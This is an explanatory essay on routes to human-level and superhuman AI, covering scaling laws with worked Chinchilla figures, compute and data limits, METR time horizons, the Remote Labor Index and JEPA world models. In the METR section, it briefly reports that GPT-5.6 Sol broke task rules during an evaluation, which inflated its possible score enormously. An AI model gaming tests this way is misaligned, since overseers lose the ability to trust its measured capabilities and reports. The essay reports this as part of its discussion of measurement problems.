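# Routes to human-level and superhuman AI, and whether to pursue them

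## What the terms mean and where AI stands

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts on almost all intellectual tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level AI within the next decade.

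Debate about human-level and superhuman AI mixes two questions. One is the technical question of how anyone could build such systems and how likely each route is to work. The other is whether anyone should build them, and on what conditions. An answer to one doesn't settle the other. An engineer may expect a route to succeed and want governments to block it, while a sceptic may welcome superintelligence in principle but think that no known method can produce it. Still, the technical answer affects what people should do, because a danger or benefit two years away calls for different action from one fifty years away.

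### Working definitions

Companies and researchers define AGI in conflicting ways, and some critics doubt that any definition will withstand scrutiny. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, offers a usable set of definitions. It defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. That standard is modest in that the median person cannot prove theorems or design a bridge, but it is hard to meet because AI ability is uneven and a system has to reach the median in almost every area. A system that does so in its weak subjects will be far above the median in its strong ones, so the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things.

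An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that, on virtually any task, reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on that one problem for ten years, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI and hand it the problem, and no system could count as better than the group. A system that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between the two definitions.

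Both terms apply only to AI that can do a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is superhuman at that task, but it is narrow AI because it does nothing else.

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. A system could be transformative without being especially clever if it were cheap enough. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which the best models stop improving but the cost of running them keeps falling. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given piece of AI work by a factor of about three. Together, these trends lower the cost of that work at least fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about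 $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The estimate assumes that both trends last, and competition could cancel some of the saving. In computer security, for example, cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use more of it.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a more direct test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it based on its work without knowing that it is an AI. AI counts as transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve.

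The remaining terms concern speed. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. The loop can stall if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. In an *intelligence explosion*, an idea the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, each round of progress comes faster than the one before. A *singularity*, in the strict sense, is growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

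Doubling times show how the last two terms differ. Suppose an AI's ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The times 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … add up to 24 months, so on paper an infinite number of doublings fits into two years, which is a singularity. Now suppose the doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. Each is still quicker than the last, so this is an intelligence explosion, but the sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every date. Real systems run into shortages and physical limits long before infinity, so their growth slows and the curve becomes S-shaped. Nobody knows at what point AI's growth would slow. "Singularity" is also used more loosely for the upheaval that people expect from an intelligence explosion, even if ability never becomes infinite.

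### What software can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. One of their reasons is that software has advantages over brains that don't depend on how clever it is.

The most obvious advantage of software over people is that it can be copied. A company that has one AGI engineer can have ten thousand as soon as it has the chips to run them, and each copy starts with everything the first one had learned. Human engineers each have to be trained from scratch, which takes years. Software can also run faster on better hardware, pause indefinitely, and move to a new machine when the old one wears out. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's language models can already take in several books in seconds.

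Memory is also easier to share. Copies of one system can exchange full records of what they have seen and done. If the copies are similar enough, they can also pool what they have learned by averaging the internal adjustments each has computed from its own experience. But a record of another learner's actions does not always contain what a system needs to work out the effects of its own.

All these advantages grow as computers improve. Brains have advantages too. Analog computation, the kind that nerve cells do, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that slow speech has been good for human thought, because people can pass on so little per second that they have to compress what they know into deep abstractions. A machine that can exchange everything has less need to form them. Models trained on human writing pick up many human abstractions second-hand,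 but whether that is enough remains unsettled.

### The machinery

Today's leading systems are *neural networks*. A neural network turns its input, such as a passage of text, into numbers and sends them through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function, and passes the result on. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, which a training program sets automatically. The weights start at random values. The program measures how wrong the network's output is, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, changes each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

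In *pretraining*, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a large share of the text on the internet. The text supplies the right answers, so no one has to label anything. Predicting well requires knowledge of grammar and many facts, and sometimes reasoning, for instance when the next word is the result of a calculation.

Predicting text does not by itself make a model good at completing tasks. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. For code, the grader can be a set of automatic tests; for conversation, it may be a second model trained on people's ratings. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring attempts.

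Developers can also improve a model's answers after training ends by increasing *test-time compute*, the computation the model uses to work out an answer. The model may write a long chain of reasoning before answering, or produce many candidate answers from which it or another program selects one.

An *agent* is a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and feeds the result back, and the model chooses again. Long tasks are hard for agents because errors compound. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that must find suppliers, compare them, ask about customisation, negotiate, pay and check delivery. If each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. At 80% per step, the figure is 26%. This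 calculation assumes that the agent never retries a failed step, so an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better.

### From Turing to a list of routes

Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine, answering in writing, could pass for a person. He also suggested that it might be easier to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult one. The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and for decades most of its work relied on rules written by hand instead of learning. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do, which did not happen. Rule-based programs worked only in narrow, well-defined domains, and funding collapsed in the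 1970s and again around 1990. Machine learning came back into favour in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which listed five paths to intelligence beyond the human level. One was artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, which he thought might plausibly reach that level first. Another was whole brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. The others were biological improvement of human brains, direct links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations of people.

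The list has since changed shape. Biological improvement and brain links upgrade people, so they are not ways to build AI. Bostrom's first path has split up as the technology became concrete, and his point about organisations now applies to groups of AI systems. Five routes to human-level AI or beyond result:

- scaling, which means improving today's kind of model with more computation, larger models and more data;
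- new kinds of learning system, for the case in which today's kind runs out;
- whole brain emulation;
- large groups of cooperating AI systems, which may achieve more together than any member could;
- AI that improves AI.

Genewein and colleagues discuss all of these except brain emulation as routes from AGI to ASI. They point out that progress can come along several routes at once, with gains that multiply. Only scaling has a long enough record to extrapolate from, so forecasts for the other routes rely much more on argument.

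### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models on general sale do work that would have seemed out of reach two years ago. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language. AI systems have also settled several famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's score as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Tests of this kind now leave little room for higher scores, and they are a limited guide to performance in ordinary paid work, where the record is more mixed.

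The best-known measure of that is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which consists of 240 freelance projects, most of which professionals had already done for clients. The projects include product animations, floor plans, data analysis and small games. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the percentage of projects that pass. The evaluators' rate of agreement is 94.4%, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

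In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5%. The top score was about 4% in February 2026, 15.8% by the middle of the year and 41.3% in November. The November figure is for Claude Fable 5.2 and comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Some of that rise comes from giving agents more time and better tools. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts. These changes cannot account for most of the rise, though. With the same setup, GPT-5.5 passed 6.3% of projects, and Claude Fable 5, which had a larger budget because it costs more to run, passed 15.8%. Anthropic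 lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the version just before the one that reached 41.3%.

Human judging is slow and expensive, but AI judging has failed so far. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. One of these projects shows how an AI judge can be too lenient. The job called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice.

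In the same tests, projects that took people longer were no harder for the AI systems. In mid-2026 the systems still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. A single "level" of AI ability on a human scale describes this pattern badly.

The 41.3% score covers only some kinds of remote work, so it does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs. The index includes 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance marketplace that supplied most of the projects. It excludes work that requires talking with clients, such as tutoring or customer service, and work whose results take months to judge. It also excludes work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, which removed much back-end programming, where AI is strong. The remaining projects lean towards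 visual and audio work. Brand and Burnham add that every project comes as one complete brief, with no back-and-forth questions, company policies or half-finished files. They expect AI systems with high scores to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time delegating and checking. Matching human performance would mean a score below 100%, since a second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first.

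Work inside an organisation looks harder still. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a general index of AI capability. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. That standard is demanding because Epoch hires specialists. A system could fall short of them and still do most of the same tasks better than the median person.

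## Scaling up today's models

Scaling is the first of the five routes. Its supporters argue that today's methods, or methods closely derived from them, will reach and then surpass human-level AI without any new discovery about the nature of intelligence.

### The case for scale

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the argument its best-known form in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He saw that in several fields of AI, researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, until a simpler method that could use far more computation overtook them. Chess programs full of hand-written strategy lost to programs that searched deeply. Speech recognisers based on knowledge of the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that learned from recordings. The same pattern followed in Go and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should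 work on general methods that keep improving as computation grows, and named search and learning as two of them. The lesson is bitter because it devalues expertise that people spent their careers acquiring.

The *scaling hypothesis* applies this thought to neural networks. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, describes and then rejects its strong form, which holds that general intelligence is latent in the statistical patterns of large and varied data, and that a large enough network will extract it. The writer Gwern Branwen explained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) why predicting text might be enough. A network first learns simple regularities such as spelling and grammar. Once it has learned those, its remaining mistakes concern facts, motives and logic, and it can reduce them only by getting better at these. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of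 predicting the culprit's name on the last page of a detective novel, which requires having followed the plot.

Supporters also cite gains from past scaling. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2 but about a hundred times as many weights. After seeing a few examples, it could translate or do simple sums, which GPT-2 did badly or not at all.

Genewein and colleagues think the link between computation and intelligence is less direct than the slogan "more search, more intelligence" implies. Brute-force search fails on almost all non-toy problems, including chess. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for instance by estimating how good a position is instead of playing it out. This objection mostly doesn't contradict Sutton's own claim, since he wanted methods that find such shortcuts for themselves. But he has since said he doubts language models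 are a good example of his lesson, because they learn from what people wrote and not from their own experience.

### How a scaling law works

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the most widely used one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models:

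L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. L is the average over many tokens.

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. Both shrink as N and D grow.

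The team's published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They describe one family of models and one body of text from 2022, so they are history and not a guide to current systems. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

- 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4/4,870 = 0.083.
- 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7/2,520 = 0.163.
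- L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took roughly the same computation. The table compares the two models, then shows what happens when weights and tokens both grow tenfold. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens (N × D), so each such step requires a hundred times as much computation.

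| Weights | Tokens | Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.3 trillion | 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests, and developers learned that their models had been too big for their data. The table also shows diminishing returns. The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.12, and the next lowers it by only 0.06.

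*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, recovered the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these, the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. They still support the advice to increase weights and data in about equal proportion.

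A predictable fall in loss doesn't show which abilities a model will gain. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90%. The model has more or less learned arithmetic. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice on a graph. Slightly better guesses at common words could produce the same fall.

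The way people score a test can also make smooth progress look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 60% of the time. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some apparent leaps in ability may be artefacts of scoring. This makes the leaps less mysterious but doesn't help forecasters much, because users usually need the whole answer. Researchers now combine many tests into a single index and extrapolate that, which gives a general trend but doesn't show what a model at a given point on it will be able to do.

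### Practice and thinking time

In 2022 scaling mostly meant more pretraining. Since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, companies have also scaled up reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

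Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task rather than for matching what people wrote, as pretraining does, so the model can find solutions that nobody has written down. But someone has to supply the tasks and a reliable way to grade them. A program can check code or a formal proof in seconds, but it may take years to confirm that a research topic was a good choice.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much today's models depend on test-time compute. The study tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 and similar models had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of questions that the best models can answer at that rate has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Models that can reason and use tools complete software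 tasks that take people many hours. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but such a wide gap suggests much of the recent progress came from reasoning at length rather than from better instant answers. Test-time compute also gives developers a reason not to build the largest models they can, since very large models are expensive to run for long.

### Ten times more each year

*Effective compute* is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a company's effective compute triples with the same data centres.

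Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three trends. Hardware improves 1.5-fold and algorithms about threefold, and both gains also make AI work cheaper. Spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Hardware gains and spending alone multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs over the past decade. The figure for algorithms is the least certain. It comes partly from image recognition, where researchers have tracked how much computation it takes to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. One recent estimate for modern models is sixfold a year, which would raise the total to more than 22.

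If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will increase a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. After ten years, a job that would occupy all of today's AI hardware for a year would take about three thousandths of a second. Companies could also run ten billion copies of a present-day model for each one they run now, which is more copies than there are people on Earth.

How much more able the best models would become depends on how ability grows with effective compute. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, ten years would bring ten steps, and progress would look steady. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow ten-billionfold, though it is unclear what that would mean. The Chinchilla formula fits the first possibility better, but it predicts loss, not ability, and scores on many benchmarks have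 been rising faster in recent years. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to measure ability on a scale that doesn't run out at 100% comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures how long a task AI can do, where "long" means the time the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

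1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software grades the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
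4. The value h is the *50% time horizon*, because the formula gives one half when t = h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

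METR found in its original March 2025 paper that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little over threefold growth a year. Progress has been faster since 2024, though the estimated rate depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. On the original tasks, the horizon doubled every 109 days over that period, or tenfold growth a year. On the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, it doubled every 89 days, or about seventeenfold growth a year.

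The table gives recent readings. The first three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's figures.

| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
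| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours to over 270 hours |

Progress has surprised even specialists. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

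The intervals are this wide mainly because METR has run short of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, and METR treats any reading above 16 hours as unreliable. Small choices in the analysis therefore have large effects. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models fell by less.

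Cheating causes even more trouble. In METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that broke the task's rules counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

The estimated growth rate of time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizon estimates are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas an error in human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers,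 the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could change.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty rises with task length from data on 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's chart therefore exaggerates progress through that early range. Above 30 minutes, where recent models lie, the relationship is close to the one METR assumes.

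The essay *METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown because it links recent fast progress to the growth of reinforcement learning, which started from a tiny share of computing budgets. A company that devotes 1% of its training computation to reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold by shifting its budget. Once the share reaches half, the company can only double the amount this way, and after that reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total budget. The essay expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027.

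It is less clear what a long horizon means for real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and their length is the time they would take someone new to the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts in METR's style with data that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies. He used the stricter 80% horizon, the length of task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Extrapolation from Epoch AI's capability index put this horizon at 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, while the company data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compared forecasts and company data for the same models, the forecasts were still 33 and 41 times too high.

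Part of that gap may come from the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index rather than measured by METR. Employees also sometimes give AI tasks that nobody could do, which especially lowers an 80% figure. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, and with Hong's tests, in which no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

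METR has started to test judgement directly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rates the test designs of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

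### Running out of text

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the main doubt about scaling may be whether it can continue long enough, rather than whether it would suffice. They find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems running very fast would together amount to superintelligence. The supply of training text is one of the nearer limits on scaling.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, which leaves room for roughly an eightfold increase. The Chinchilla recipe increases the number of weights in proportion to the text, so eight times the text requires 64 times the computation. If the computation used for training grows fourfold a year, it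 will increase that much in three years.

Models can write new text to train on, but a model that learns from its own unfiltered output gains little and can get worse, because it copies its mistakes and loses rare material. This approach is more promising if something improves the output before the model trains on it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, worked this way. Its network suggested promising moves, a search program looked ahead to find better ones, and the network then trained on the search results, so each round started from a stronger player. A language model can do something similar by spending a long time on a problem, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training its successor to give such answers immediately.

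Genewein and colleagues also point to two other sources of data: simulations, which turn more computation directly into more experience, and conversations with a billion or more users. They conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without fundamentally blocking it. That seems right for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In subjects where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a plausible one, a model has no dependable way to filter its own output, so the limited supply of human text matters more.

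### Power, chips and money

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI judged that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. Such a run might need several gigawatts if done at a single site, the output of several large power stations, though developers could spread the work over many sites.

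Memory limits scaling in two ways. Inside a data centre, chips must move data between memory and processor and exchange results with thousands of other chips. Genewein and colleagues warn that, as models grow, this traffic can take more time than the calculation, so each extra chip adds less. A partial remedy is the *mixture of experts*, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token, which keeps the cost of trillion-weight models manageable. Memory chips are also scarce. In December 2026, Android Authority reported an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available capacity.

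Funding may limit scaling before physical constraints do. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives the year's capital spending plans as about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is roughly $740 billion, compared with the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for the same companies in 2025. Not all of this spending is on AI. The 1.8-fold increase is large but still below the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the effective compute estimate. Spending could not grow 2.5-fold a year for a decade anyway, because from $740 billion it would exceed the output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion a year, by 2032.

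Scaling doesn't depend on spending alone. If spending grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, effective compute would still rise about eightfold a year. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, or more than a millionfold in a decade. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, which is doubtful because researchers find better algorithms partly by running ever larger experiments. If AI earns enough, that revenue could also pay for further growth in spending. A company that relies on scaling alone needs those earnings sooner than one that finds cheaper methods.

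### What researchers expected

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey as part of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, but the majority was large.

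At about that time the best model had a time horizon of around an hour. Since then the horizon has grown more than tenfold, AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. Whether this counts against the majority depends on what "current approaches" meant. The doubters have a good case if it meant training larger networks on more text, since much of the later progress relied on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. But if it meant today's kind of neural networks with any training that helps them, progress has been much faster than the answers would suggest, although no system yet matches the median person on nearly every intellectual task.

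Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that even the extended approach is not enough for human-level AI without additions such as learning that continues after deployment. They class most of these additions as evolutions of the present approach, so a supporter of scaling could accept those without giving up the route.

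## Building new kinds of learning system

Supporters of the second route think today's models lack something that more computation will not supply, but they disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks it is a model of how the physical world responds to actions. David Silver and Richard Sutton think it is experience that the system gains for itself, and other researchers point to lasting memory or logic. Some of these proposals would only add parts to present systems, while others would be *paradigm shifts*, which replace the architecture or the way it learns.

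### World models and JEPA

A *world model* is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that an ordinary reinforcement learner has to start again when its task changes, whereas an agent with a world model can keep what it has learned about its environment and use it to pursue a new goal.

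Language models pick up some of this from text, but what they learn can be patchy. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with a model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when it had to detour, so it had probably learned common sequences of turns rather than a usable map. The article also reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks.

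LeCun's 2022 proposal is more definite. Much of any video frame is unpredictable detail, which is a problem for the obvious way to train a world model, having it predict the next frame pixel by pixel. Suppose a ball rolls past a tree whose leaves cover 10,000 pixels, each flickering at random between black (0) and white (1). The best guess for each leaf pixel is grey (0.5), which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the pixel turns out black or white, or 2,500 for the whole tree. If the ball covers 50 pixels, predicting it in entirely the wrong place adds at most 100. The ball's position, the one thing a robot needs to know, therefore accounts for under 4% of the total error.

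A model can assign a probability to every possible next token in a text, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. Even so, many different sentences express the same thought, and a planner can work without predicting which of them comes next.

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) therefore never predicts the raw data. A network called the encoder, E, turns each observation into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. A second network, the predictor P, takes the current embedding and an action and outputs the embedding it expects next. In slightly simplified form, *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as

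‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

Here o is the present observation, a is the action and o′ is what the camera saw afterwards. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. The encoder can lower this distance by omitting the leaves, since nothing in o helps to predict them. It could also reduce the distance to zero by giving every observation the same embedding, a useless solution that researchers call *collapse* (*AD-E2E-JEPA*, 2026). The second term, R, prevents this by penalising embeddings that bunch together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

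*RoboJEPA* (2026) uses such a model to plan in roughly this way:

1. The encoder computes embeddings for the current camera image and for a picture of the goal.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, and the predictor works through each one step by step while the robot stays still.
3. The planner scores each sequence by how close its last predicted embedding comes to the goal's.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks again, and plans afresh.

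Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from a small amount of robot data. It could then guide a robot arm through tasks it had not practised. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it takes about 16 seconds to choose an action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

Newer versions do better, at least in simulation. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained one small model both to predict and to suggest plausible actions, so that the planner no longer starts from random ones. It succeeded in 93.5% of attempts across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for an earlier JEPA. Most of the goals were 25 steps away. On four of the tasks, with goals 100 steps away, it succeeded in 46.2% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the earlier model. Errors compound over a long plan, as they do over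 an agent's long task. To address this, LeCun proposes a stack of JEPAs in which the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. Another limitation is that the goal is given as a picture, which suits a task like moving a block much better than one like running a company.

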